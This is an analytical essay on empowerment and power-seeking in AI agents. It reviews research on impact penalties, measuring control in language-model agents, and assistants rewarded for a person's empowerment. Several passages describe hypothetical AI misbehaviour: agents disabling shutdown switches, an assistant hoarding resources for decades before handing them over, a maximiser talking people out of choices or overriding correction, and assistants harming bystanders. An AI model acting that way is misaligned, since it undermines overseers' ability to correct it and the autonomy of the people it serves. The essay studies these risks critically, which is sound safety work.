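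More importantly, a higher bound doesn't mean a better state. In a counterexample from the same paper, an agent in one world can reach either of two outcomes with certainty, which gives it 1 bit. In another world, it can aim at any of three outcomes and hits its target 77% of the time, which gives it only 0.57 bits. Yet J is 0.95 in the noisy world and 0.80 in the certain one. Part of that difference comes from the scaling, which makes rewards vary more where there are more outcomes. If every reward had a variance of 1, J would be slightly lower in the noisy world, at 0.55 against 0.56. But if the noisy skills hit their target 80% of the time, J is higher in the noisy world even on this common scale, at 0.59 against 0.56, although the agent has only 0.66 bits there.

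The guarantee fails altogether in two situations. The first can arise in a continuous world, where an agent may have any number of distinguishable skills that all end within a tiny distance of one another. If rewards change smoothly with position, these skills all earn nearly the same reward, so even unlimited empowerment brings almost no benefit. The second arises when rewards depend only on things the skills don't affect. For example, an agent with full control of a register gains nothing from that control if every possible task concerns which room the agent is in.

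The number of bits of empowerment is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent could achieve, whether useful or harmful. Designers can't rely on empowerment to prepare an agent for later tasks, and overseers can't assume that an agent with low empowerment is harmless.

### The claim about AIXI

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) make the stronger claim that an ideal reward-maximising agent also maximises empowerment. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter that considers every computable environment, weights each by how well it fits experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. Self-AIXI is a variant that learns by predicting its own actions, using a mixture of policies written ζ.

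Their argument rests on an identity:

variational empowerment = empowerment − sum over steps of KL(π* ‖ ζ)

Here π* is the optimal policy. As Self-AIXI learns, its predictions approach π* and the KL terms shrink to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment is then at its maximum, and that universal agents seek power both for its own sake and for reward.

The conclusion that AIXI seeks power for its own sake doesn't follow. The identity has the same form as the Barber–Agakov bound, where the KL term is the gap between the estimate and the true value. Closing that gap raises the estimate without changing the true empowerment. For example, an agent locked in a cell where its actions change nothing can still predict its own behaviour perfectly. Its variational empowerment is then at its maximum, which is zero. To support the conclusion, the argument would have to show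 that AIXI moves to states with higher empowerment when reward gives it no reason to.

Hayashi and Takahashi's derivation of the identity has a further problem. It replaces the decoder, which infers an action from what happened afterwards, with the optimal policy, which gives the probability of an action from what happened before. If an agent always takes the same optimal action, that action is perfectly predictable from what happened before, but the mutual information between the agent's actions and the future is zero.

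They also link AIXI to active inference, a theory in which agents act to minimise expected free energy. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* reports an earlier claim that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all policies are equally risky, meaning that their expected observations are equally far from those the agent prefers. An agent with rewards to pursue rarely faces equally risky policies, so the link gives little support to the claim about AIXI. There is still the instrumental argument that AIXI may well seek control because control helps it earn reward, as in the theorems of Turner and colleagues.

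### Keeping options open as a constraint

Designers can also use the mathematics of options to restrain an agent. They give it an ordinary task and subtract a penalty from its reward for changing what is possible. They measure the change against a baseline, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. It compares how easily the agent can reach each state now with how easily it could have reached that state under the baseline, and penalises the average loss. If half of all states contain an intact vase, breaking the vase makes those states unreachable and incurs a penalty of 0.5. Gains in reachability are not penalised. An agent that stops an operator from switching it off loses access to the off state but keeps access to all the others, so in a world of a thousand states its penalty is about a thousandth.

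Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published in 2020, replaces states with goals. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent compares the value it could attain after an action with the value it could attain after doing nothing. The penalty is the average size of these differences, whether the action raised or lowered the value.

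That makes it a penalty on gaining power as well as on destroying things. Picking up the key in the locked room raises the number of reachable places from eight to sixteen. If the auxiliary goals are uniform random rewards, the average attainable value per step rises from 0.889 to 0.941, so the penalty is 0.052, exactly the rise in POWER. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, while disabling the switch lets the agent choose among three lasting states, the penalty for disabling it is the average absolute difference between the best of those three rewards and the reward of the off state, which is 0.35. Whether that stops the agent depends on the weight of the penalty and on how much the task is worth.

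*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, 2016) considered the seemingly simpler approach of penalising the agent's own empowerment and found a serious flaw. Empowerment doesn't measure how large the agent's effects are. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses gives the agent two outcomes to choose from, so it counts as one bit, the same as the switch on a desk lamp. Conversely, if a bystander writes down everything the agent does, the agent gets the maximum score because its actions are fully recorded in the world, even though the effect is trivial.

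The objection also applies to POWER if rewards are independent across states. A choice between two outcomes has a POWER of 2/3 whether it affects a lamp or a million houses. A measure can give these choices different values only if it includes what people care about, for example through auxiliary goals based on the householders' interests. Objectives based on human power are attempts at something like this.

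Penalising empowerment also creates bad incentives. An agent that can either break a vase or leave it alone has one bit of control over the vase, and it can avoid the penalty for that bit by breaking the vase. The penalty also reverses the agent's incentive in the shutdown example. At 2 bits a step, the penalty totals 20 bits if the agent keeps running and 2 if it stops after this step, so unless the task is worth more than the difference, the agent will have itself switched off before finishing it.

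### Measuring control in language-model agents

Most of these results concern grids, games and ideal agents. Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner extended the measurements to language-model agents in their 2025 paper *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Their algorithm, EELMA, estimates effective empowerment from the text of an agent's exchanges with its environment. They tested it on language games and web browsing.

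The estimates correlated strongly with the agents' average performance on tasks. They also varied with the model's size, how much of the exchange it could remember and whether it reasoned in writing before acting. The states and actions with the highest estimates were often turning points in what the agent could do later. Song and his co-authors propose the measure as a way to evaluate and monitor agents without designing a separate test for every ability.

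That measures how much control the agents exert, but a high value doesn't show that they seek it. An agent that is good at its tasks will bring about different results in different circumstances, so one would expect the correlation with performance from competence alone. The sign of power-seeking would be control that the task doesn't require. An experimenter could offer two equally good ways to finish a job, one of which also gives the agent an administrator's password, and record how often the agent chooses that one. Repeating the trial with a password that opens nothing would show how much of the preference is due to the access the password gives.

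## Rewarding an assistant for a person's empowerment

The agents described so far seek control for themselves, but an assistant can seek it for somebody else. The channel then runs from the person's actions to future states, and the assistant's behaviour becomes part of the channel:

E_H(s) = max over p(a_H) of I(A_H; S′ | s, π_R)

Here A_H is the person's action and π_R is the assistant's policy. The maximum ranges only over ways of choosing the person's action. The assistant receives E_H as its reward, so it learns to behave in ways that let the person's choices make more difference, without inferring what the person wants. (The formula counts only the person the assistant serves, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that such help can leave a bystander with less control.)

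Suppose a person on a grid can stay put or step in any of four directions, but heavy blocks fill all four neighbouring cells. Every action has the same result, so the person has 0 bits of empowerment. If the assistant clears one side, there are two possible outcomes and the person has 1 bit. Clearing a second side raises this to 1.58 bits, and clearing all four raises it to 2.32. With a horizon of one step, the person's empowerment rises by the same amount whichever side the assistant clears first, even if one opens onto a dead end and another onto the street. With a longer horizon, clearing the street side would raise it more.

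An assistant can also increase a person's empowerment by taking instructions. A robot that fetches whichever of four objects the person points at gives them 2 bits of control over what arrives, even if they can't reach the objects themselves. If the robot picks the object itself, the person has no control over what arrives, even if the robot chooses well.

### Three channels in place of three laws

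Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, started from the rules in Isaac Asimov's stories, which say that a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. A robot can't apply these rules directly, because a word like "harm" has no obvious meaning in terms of its sensors, and even lawyers disagree about what it covers. Salge and Polani therefore looked for quantities that a robot could calculate:

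| Asimov's rule | Channel the robot tries to keep wide |
|---|---|
| Do not harm people | From the person's actions to what the person later senses |
| Obey people | From the person's actions to the robot's later state |
| Protect yourself | From the robot's actions to what the robot later senses |

An injury usually reduces what a person can do, so a robot rewarded for the person's empowerment has an incentive to prevent injuries. This incentive can protect the person better than an emergency stop can. For example, switching off a robot that is steadying someone's ladder could make them fall.

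The three quantities can conflict. A robot that follows an order to enter a burning building maintains the second quantity but may lose the third. Asimov's laws come in order of priority, but these quantities don't, so the robot needs weights or a ranking before it can act on them.

Salge and Polani offered proof-of-principle scenarios and did not claim a complete account of ethical behaviour. They treated these quantities as secondary to the robot's main job, for instance as a way to choose between equally good methods of doing it. They also cited a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

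### The first test with people

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned the idea into a reward for reinforcement learning. (The title stands for "assistance via empowerment".) The assistant's reward is

R = R_original + c · E_H

where R_original covers whatever else the assistant should do, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the person's empowerment.

Their first experiment used a grid like the one above. A simulated person walked straight towards a goal, and an assistant that couldn't see the goal moved the blocks. The assistant estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and the blocks. Du and colleagues compared this method with goal inference, in which the assistant keeps a list of candidate goals and updates their probabilities after each of the person's moves.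 They ran 100 trials and counted a trial as a failure after 1,000 steps. The step counts below are averages over successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
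| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the goal by mistake. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither did anything useful again. An assistant seeking to increase the person's empowerment would have moved the block because it was in the person's way. A real person might have shouted or pointed, so the failure rates depend partly on how little the simulated person could communicate.

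For continuous worlds, Du and colleagues replaced the count with the variance of the final states after random actions. This is quick to compute, but it measures how far apart the outcomes are instead of how many the person can choose between. Two places ten metres apart have a variance of 25 square metres and offer 1 bit of empowerment, while eight places in a row, one metre apart, have a variance of 5.25 square metres and offer 3 bits. Random disturbances also raise the variance, so the measure assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere.

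They tested it on Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a marked landing site. The player and the assistant shared the controls. The assistant could not see the site, but it remembered the player's last 20 inputs. Its reward during training also depended on landing at the site, so the experiment tested empowerment as an addition to a task reward rather than a substitute for one.

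With simulated players, the empowerment bonus raised the landing rate from 8.5% to 30.7% for a player who often pressed the wrong button, but made almost no difference for one who reacted slowly (38.4% without it, 37.3% with it). Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each version of the assistant, in an order that varied between participants. They landed 17% of the time without the bonus and 33% with it (p < 0.0001). With the bonus, the assistant slowed and steadied the craft, which made steering easier but gave players less control over the side thrusters. Players agreed more strongly that this version made parts of the task easier, but their sense of control did not differ significantly after correction for the number of questions. When the weight c was too high, the assistant kept the craft hovering instead of landing.

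### Counting the choices a person has

Du and colleagues needed a simulator to try out actions on the person's behalf. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn by watching. They call the agent it helps the leader, and they measure the leader's choice in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might be in after n steps.
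- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

All three depend on how the leader behaves. In a deterministic world, entropic choice equals the effective empowerment of that behaviour. In a noisy world it is higher, because it doesn't subtract the noise. If a person on ice slides to one of five cells at random whatever they do, their entropic choice is 2.32 bits and their empowerment is zero. The calculation treats the assistant's own actions as known, so the assistant can't raise the score by moving at random.

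In one test, a door stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch, and the leader needed to go through the door to reach an apple. The assistant learned to stand on the switch when it looked far enough ahead. In another test, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a corridor. With a high discount factor, the assistant blocked the corridor's entrance when its horizon was short, because the leader would have little choice in a dead end, and stayed out of the way when its horizon was long. When Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' method on both tests, the assistant opened the door at horizons of two to five steps and left the corridor clear at horizons of one or two, so it passed both tests only at a horizon of two.

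Larger tests used immediate choice alone. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The assistant learned to cooperate about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three assistants protected the leader from its pursuers better than assistants trained on the leader's reward, probably because choice changes at every step, while the leader's reward changed mainly when the leader was caught. In a test without movement, the assistant handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers with different tastes. The consumers failed to get what they wanted on about 8% of attempts, both with this assistant and with one that knew their tastes, compared with 34% when resources were handed out at random.

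In the foraging and tag games, the program computed the reward directly from the leader's policy, which is impossible with a real person. Immediate choice also measures unpredictability as much as freedom. Someone who knows which of five open doors to take scores zero, while someone who is lost and picks at random scores 2.32 bits.

### Learning which actions matter

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, kept the subtraction of noise and made the estimate work with images. Their assistant maximises the person's effective empowerment, summed over time with a discount. For each recorded step, its reward is

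log2 [ P(s⁺ | s, a_H, a_R) / P(s⁺ | s, a_R) ]

where a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the assistant, and s⁺ is the state at a random later time. The ratio compares a prediction that uses the person's action with one that does not. Suppose a person presses one of two buttons equally often, and each button lights its own lamp. When the left lamp comes on after a press of the left button, the ratio is 1/0.5 and the reward is 1 bit. If the assistant has disconnected the buttons, the person's action predicts nothing and the reward is zero.

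Three networks estimate the ratio. One represents the current state with both actions, another represents it with only the assistant's action, and the third represents the later state. Contrastive training, whose limits an earlier section described, trains the first two to match the third when the later state actually followed. Each of the first two is scored on how well it matches the third, and the difference between the scores is the logarithm of the ratio, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

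Myers and colleagues also asked whether a more empowered person gets more of what they want. They prove that

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where E is the discounted sum of effective empowerment in natural units, J is the person's average reward over many possible goals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is about 2.718. The number β describes how reliably the person picks better actions, with 0 meaning entirely at random. A high E therefore guarantees a certain J, under four conditions:

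- The person's goals are uniformly distributed, so no state is more likely to be wanted than another.
- Every state can be reached from every starting state.
- The person is Boltzmann-rational, which means choosing an action with a probability proportional to e raised to β times its value.
- The discount factor γ is close enough to 1.

The last condition makes the guarantee weak. Suppose a person decides at every step which of two rooms to be in next, and picks each room half the time. They have complete control over where they go, but because they can always change rooms again, today's choice gives almost no information about where they will be much later. The discounted sum is 0.38 bits with γ at 0.5, 0.07 bits at 0.9 and 0.007 bits at 0.99. The theorem applies as γ approaches 1, where the reward it guarantees in this example shrinks towards zero.

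The experiments are better evidence. On the grid with two blocks, the new assistant did about as well as that of Du and colleagues, though it learned more slowly. With five to ten blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The second test was Overcooked, a game about cooking together in a small kitchen, with a simulated cook trained to imitate people. The average scores were:

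| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Reward inference | Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one episode, the assistant waited until the cook had put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, following the cook's lead instead of filling a second pot that was nearly full.

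Reward inference did no better than random help in two kitchens and only slightly better in the third, so beating it shows little about how the new method would compare with goal inference done well. The new method also outperformed random help in all three kitchens, which is more informative. However, it needs access to the person's actions and has to learn by trial and error alongside them, and the experiments involved no real people.

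### Stopping where the decisions begin

A coding assistant that suggests a long block of code may get most of it right but make one wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stop earlier. Their method, Empower, teaches a model to write the predictable parts and leave the decisions to the programmer.

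A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Empower starts from finished programs. It cuts each one at a random point and uses a model to work out how probable the actual continuation was. It then keeps the longest stretch that satisfies

−log2 π̂(continuation | text so far) < η

where π̂ is the model's probability for the whole stretch and η is a threshold. This means that the stretch must have a probability above 2^−η. The assistant learns to write that stretch and then stop.

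Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60. The joint probability is 0.89 for the first four and 0.54 for all five. With η at 0.32, the limit is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer. Because the probabilities multiply, the rule also cuts off long stretches that contain no decision. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the assistant stops after 22 tokens.

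The link to empowerment is that an action can't carry more information about the future than there was uncertainty about the action. If A is the next token the person writes and S⁺ is the later text, then

I(A; S⁺ | s) ≤ H(A | s)

Typing a predictable token therefore gives the person almost no empowerment, so the assistant can type it and let the person reach the next real choice sooner. To apply this, Ellis and colleagues assume that a language model predicts text about as the person would write it, and that the probability of the single recorded continuation is a good enough estimate of the entropy. They call the result a rough approximation.

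Under this bound, low entropy proves low empowerment, but high entropy doesn't prove that a choice is important. Choosing among four equally likely names for a variable carries 2 bits but doesn't change what the program does, while choosing between "less than" and "less than or equal to" carries at most 1 bit and may determine whether the program works. Counting the whole text as the outcome doesn't help, because the name is part of the text and choosing it therefore counts as control. The same problem arose with the agent whose sensors recorded all its actions.

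### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained three small language models on attempted solutions to 4,138 competition problems. Gemma-3-27B, another language model, wrote these solutions as a stand-in for human text. The researchers tested the assistants on 554 new problems, with a larger language model playing the programmer. At each turn, this model accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and wrote up to ten tokens of its own.

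When Gemma played the programmer, it solved 17% to 18% of problems with Empower and at most 10% with any alternative. When Llama-3.3-70B did, Empower again gave the best results for all three assistants, though for one the lead was within the margin of error (21.8% against 19.8%). Llama accepted more suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens than it did with Empower, but solved fewer problems, so acceptance alone is a poor measure of help.

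The original abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports an average improvement of 192% for Empower over an assistant trained on fixed-length continuations. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits this figure. In the detailed results, only one assistant with one simulated programmer shows a gain of about that size, with 28.2% for Empower and 9.7% for the baseline. Averaged over the three assistants, the gain over the 20-token version of the baseline is 98% with one programmer and 117% with the other. The tables have no result for the programmers working alone, so they show that Empower helped more than other assistants but not that it was better than no assistant.

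### Eighteen people and two problems

In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower, while the other was untrained and limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

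| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 of 18 (78%) | 4 of 18 |
| People who found it more relevant | 11 of 18 (61%) | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The one-sided p-value for the preference is 0.015, which is the probability that 14 or more of the 18 participants would prefer Empower if they chose at random. The two-sided p-value is 0.03. This suggests that most people like the participants would prefer Empower, but the size of the majority is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 94%. The difference in relevance could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The clearest survey result was that 17 of the 18 said they had to delete less of Empower's work.

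The 31% higher acceptance rate is a relative figure, and the absolute difference is less than two percentage points. Because Empower made fewer suggestions, people accepted only about 17 from it, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. The reported p-value of 0.0002 is roughly what one gets by treating the nearly 10,000 suggestions as independent. The evidence is probably weaker than that p-value implies, because suggestions to the same person are not independent.

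It is also unclear why people preferred Empower. Its suggestions were rarer and about half as long, and people might like any assistant that interrupts less. A fairer comparison would be with an assistant trained to make suggestions that are as short and rare as Empower's but stop at arbitrary points. The simulations included assistants trained on fixed lengths, but the user study did not.

A further doubt is that the simulations and the user study used very different thresholds for what counts as obvious. The simulations used an η of 0.32, which requires a probability above 80%. In a pilot study, people tended to prefer an η of 4, so the main study used that. It allows any stretch of text with a probability above 1 in 16, which can include text that many people would not write.

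Coding is a convenient test because a program records every choice and a person can reject a bad suggestion with one key. The participants had also worked on the problem for 25 minutes before the assistants appeared, so they probably had a plan. An assistant that finishes the line they have in mind is useful then, but someone who doesn't know how to begin may want the assistant to make some decisions. The study didn't report whether people solved more problems with Empower. It also can't show how the method would work for an agent that acts in the world, where the person may be unable to undo a step.

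### When it is better to infer the goal

Goal inference needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people act when they pursue each one. An assistant rewarded for a person's empowerment needs neither, but it has to know how the person's actions affect the future, and its designer has to choose the horizon and which outcomes count. Methods based on effective empowerment also depend on the person's current behavior. For example, if someone never uses the stairs because a box blocks the way, records of their behavior won't show that the stairs matter to them.

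The choice between goal inference and empowerment depends on how likely the list of candidate goals is to omit the true one and how bad a failure would be. In the experiment by Du and colleagues with the person trapped in the centre, goal inference with two candidates took 2.57 steps when the true goal was among them, compared with 4.80 for empowerment. When the true goal was missing, goal inference failed 45% of the time. If a failure counts as 20 steps, goal inference is better on average as long as the list contains the true goal at least 73% of the time. If a failure counts as 1,000 steps, that threshold rises to 99.5%.

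Goal inference also lets a robot help in a different way. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot that knows where a person is going can carry the person there, while a robot that seeks the person's empowerment clears the hallway so they can walk. An exhausted person may prefer to be carried, but someone learning to walk again may not. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods. When their goal-inferring assistant had put a block on the goal and learned nothing more while the person waited, switching to empowerment would have led it to move the block.

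## What can go wrong when a person's empowerment is the objective

Assistants rewarded for a person's empowerment have cleared paths on grids and completed lines of code. In 2022 the writer Jacob Cannell argued that the same objective could guide an AI far more capable than people, and that such an AI could be safe without a detailed model of human values.

### The case for leaving values out

Cannell applies instrumental convergence to people. Whether they want to found a school, cure a disease or see the world, they need money, health, knowledge and time. The more distant their aims, the more similar their plans for the next few years. An AI could therefore help all of them by providing these things, without knowing what each of them wanted.

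Trying to learn a person's aims instead of empowering them is risky, because people's values are complicated and change. A 20-year-old can't say what she will want at 60, and an AI that spends forty years optimising its best guess will keep every early mistake. Options remain valuable even when her future goals are uncertain. Cannell expects that, for a wide class of values, maximising a person's empowerment is equivalent to serving the widest possible range of goals they might come to have.

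He also thinks this objective would be no harder to build than a selfish one. An AI that seeks its own empowerment has to predict possible futures, find itself in them and estimate how much control it has there. An AI that seeks a person's empowerment has to do the same for the person, so most technical obstacles to building it are also obstacles to building the selfish one. And because the person's power would include power over the AI, he finds it plausible that the AI would eventually hand over control. He uses empowerment to stand in for only the long-term part of what people want, and learned values deal with the rest.

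The argument depends most on the claim that, for patient people, the plan that maximises options also best serves their goals. The theorems about POWER don't establish this for any particular person, because that person's goal may be among the minority for which it is false.

An AI that maximises a person's options would advise her to save her money, which may not be her best plan. Suppose her savings grow by 5% a year and she wants to spend as much as possible, counting later spending for less. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, waiting a year multiplies the value of her money by 0.9975, so she should spend it now. With a factor of 0.99, waiting multiplies it by about 1.04, so she should save, as the AI advises. Patience brings her best plan closer to the AI's, as Cannell says. But if she has ten years to live, she should spend everything in the tenth, when the AI would still advise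 her to save.

### Things people want for themselves

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that people want fun, company and freedom from pain for their own sake. Evolution may have given people a taste for company because company led to influence and so to more children, but someone who enjoys an evening with friends isn't there for the influence. An AI that treats the evening only as a means to influence will replace it when it finds a better means. Byrnes added that the values furthest from empowerment determine what kind of future people get, so it would be a mistake to let them drift.

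Cannell accepted most of the evolutionary story but argued that fun and curiosity are approximations to empowerment that evolution built in, so an empowering AI would keep or improve them. He counted sex as the main exception. He also predicted that people who outgrow their biology will compete for resources, which would push their values toward empowerment whatever the AI does. Many people would want to prevent that outcome. The claim about fun and curiosity doesn't answer Byrnes either, because people discard an approximation once they have something more exact.

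Byrnes also imagined an AI that could spend Monday either gathering resources to give the person on Tuesday or brainwashing the person into being hungrier for power, so that they gather more themselves for the rest of their life. He couldn't see how the formula would distinguish the good option from the bad one. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would do better by creating the wealth itself.

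That may hold for creating wealth, but not for keeping it. A person's potential empowerment at any moment doesn't depend on what they want, because it is a maximum over everything they could do. But the assistant's total reward depends on the states the person later visits. If someone plans to give a fortune away, the assistant can preserve their options by talking them out of it, while giving up almost nothing.

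Another critic argued that this pressure would make different values converge, so that a kind person, a sadist and a machine that wants paperclips would all end up wanting power. Cannell answered that the AI has no incentive to change people's long-term goals, though it might want to make people more patient. Cannell also argued that the AI must preserve a person's identity for "their empowerment" to mean anything. The critic replied that a maximiser would treat identity as a constraint and look for the version of the person who has the most control and still passes the identity test.

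### Choices that use options up

Cannell agrees that an AI devoted purely to someone's empowerment would always advise against a $100 dinner. But he argues that much spending only converts one kind of power into another. For example, dinner with friends strengthens friendships, and a submarine trip brings knowledge and a good story. He would rely on learned values for the rest, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home.

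The AI then needs to know where the short term ends. One critic pointed to the Lunar Lander experiment by Du and colleagues, in which too much weight on empowerment kept the craft hovering. Cannell attributed this to the game being too short, since a pilot with limited fuel and years of life ahead keeps more options by landing. He is probably right about that case. But with a long horizon, the AI hoards instead of hovering. It also can't give the woman in her tenth year the advice she needs, because spending the money leaves her with fewer options however far ahead the AI looks.

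The most difficult case is a person who wants to die. A critic imagined someone who decides, after 500 good years, that they have lived long enough. Cannell conceded that an AI maximising only this person's empowerment would never favour their death, but he considered this an advantage of the objective. His example is Bob, who is happy until a cosmic ray causes a tumour that makes him suicidal. Cannell argues that the earlier Bob would want the AI to intervene, and that nearly everyone in Bob's state would choose relief from suffering over death if relief were available.

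This is convincing for Bob, whose wish has a cause he would want removed. It barely applies to a considered decision to die, or to suffering that nobody can relieve, and several countries allow assisted dying. Cannell also suggested that a person with enough power could overrule the AI. The critic replied that if people have to overrule it, their safety depends on its willingness to accept correction, not on the objective. The same conflict arises in less extreme cases, whenever someone wants to be bound by a choice, like a protester who has herself tied to a tree.

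### Control without understanding

A capable maximiser might also satisfy the definition in a way nobody intended. It could seat a person in front of a box with 16 keys, each leading to a different future for the world, and scramble the connections so that the person has no idea which key does what. The person would have 4 bits of empowerment, and a longer code could give them any number of bits, but they would still get the future they wanted only by chance.

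Cannell prefers to measure an agent's control over the state of the world rather than over what it observes, because a mirror or a program that repeats whatever one types gives it a lot of control over its observations. He also noted that counting every possible output exaggerates a person's power. Some string of characters would unlock billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but nobody can work out which one, so he would count only the outputs a person could realistically produce.

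This rule excludes the lucky string but not the box, because anyone can press any of its 16 keys. The person doesn't know what result each key will produce, but mutual information doesn't require that knowledge.

### Whether the assistant needs power first

An assistant can open a door for someone with the power it already has, but to make them rich or cure their illness, it may first need money, computers and influence of its own. Cannell thinks that many ways of empowering a person would involve the AI improving its own abilities, and that it would probably need some drive toward its own empowerment to get started.

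A small calculation shows how long an assistant could delay handing resources over to a person. Suppose the assistant's resources would give the person 10 bits of empowerment now, and the assistant can double them every year, adding one bit each time. The person has nothing until the handover, after which the resources stop growing. With a yearly discount factor γ, handing over after T years is worth γ^T · (10 + T), up to a constant factor. If γ is 0.9, the assistant should hand everything over at once. If γ is 0.99, it should wait about 90 years, which is worth about four times as much as handing over immediately.

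For those 90 years, the person would have to trust the assistant's intentions. Cannell himself warns that instrumental convergence would make it hard to tell an altruistic AI from a selfish one by its words and deeds. An assistant that shared its resources along the way would be easier to trust, but sharing would serve the objective only if it didn't slow growth too much.

An assistant can also gain power without planning to. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) illustrates this with a robot that opens boxes of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. The person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches, and only the robot can read the rest. A robot whose objective is to increase the person's power hands over the switches the person can read and goes on to the next box, because handing over the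 others would take time without helping anyone. It therefore ends up with more switches than the person. It also flips the switches it kept if the next box won't open otherwise.

### Who pays for the user's options

Giving a sadist more options can leave his victims with fewer, and the same problem can arise when the user isn't malicious. Cannell accepted that maximising a single person's empowerment could be a tragic failure. He suggested empowering humanity more broadly, but left open how to combine different people's empowerment.

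*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures the harm to a bystander by comparing two assistants in the same surroundings. One is trained to help the user, and the other is a reference that acts at random. For each, the measure adds up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, with a discount:

D = bystander's total with the reference − bystander's total with the trained assistant

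If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

A theorem in the paper gives a condition for this. A move counts as a trade-off if, compared with the reference, it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least d bits. Suppose the trained assistant makes n extra trade-offs, after discounting, and the bystander gains at most g bits from everything else the assistant does. The bystander loses overall if n · d is greater than g. If n is 5 and d is 0.4, the extra trade-offs lower the bystander's empowerment by at least 2 bits, so the bystander is worse off unless the assistant's other effects raise it by at least that much.

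This does little more than add up terms, and it doesn't predict how often an assistant will make such moves. The total can also count the same harm more than once, because the harm assigned to each move includes everything that follows. If the assistant needs three pushes to block a passage, each push may count as the loss of the passage, and g has to be large enough to cover the extra counted harm.

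The experiments used 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. One version of each assistant maximised the user's empowerment over three steps, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with standard errors of 2 to 5 percentage points.

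| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without a body of its own | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Making the assistant more capable did not always increase harm. For the empowerment maximiser, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box, perhaps because it then had more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander. The power to freeze people made the goal-inference assistant far more harmful, but not the empowerment maximiser. The paper's hypothesis is that an assistant pursuing one goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. The calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so stopping them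 gains little.

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. Those that could only push sometimes stopped on the bystander's goal. Others made a bottleneck out of boxes and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user didn't need that corner.

That last case counts as harm only because a random assistant would eventually have moved the box. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the trained one would have taken nothing away. Any fall in the total also counts as harm under the definition, however small, so chance differences alone could produce rates near 50%. The 96% is therefore much stronger evidence than the 43% or the 49%.

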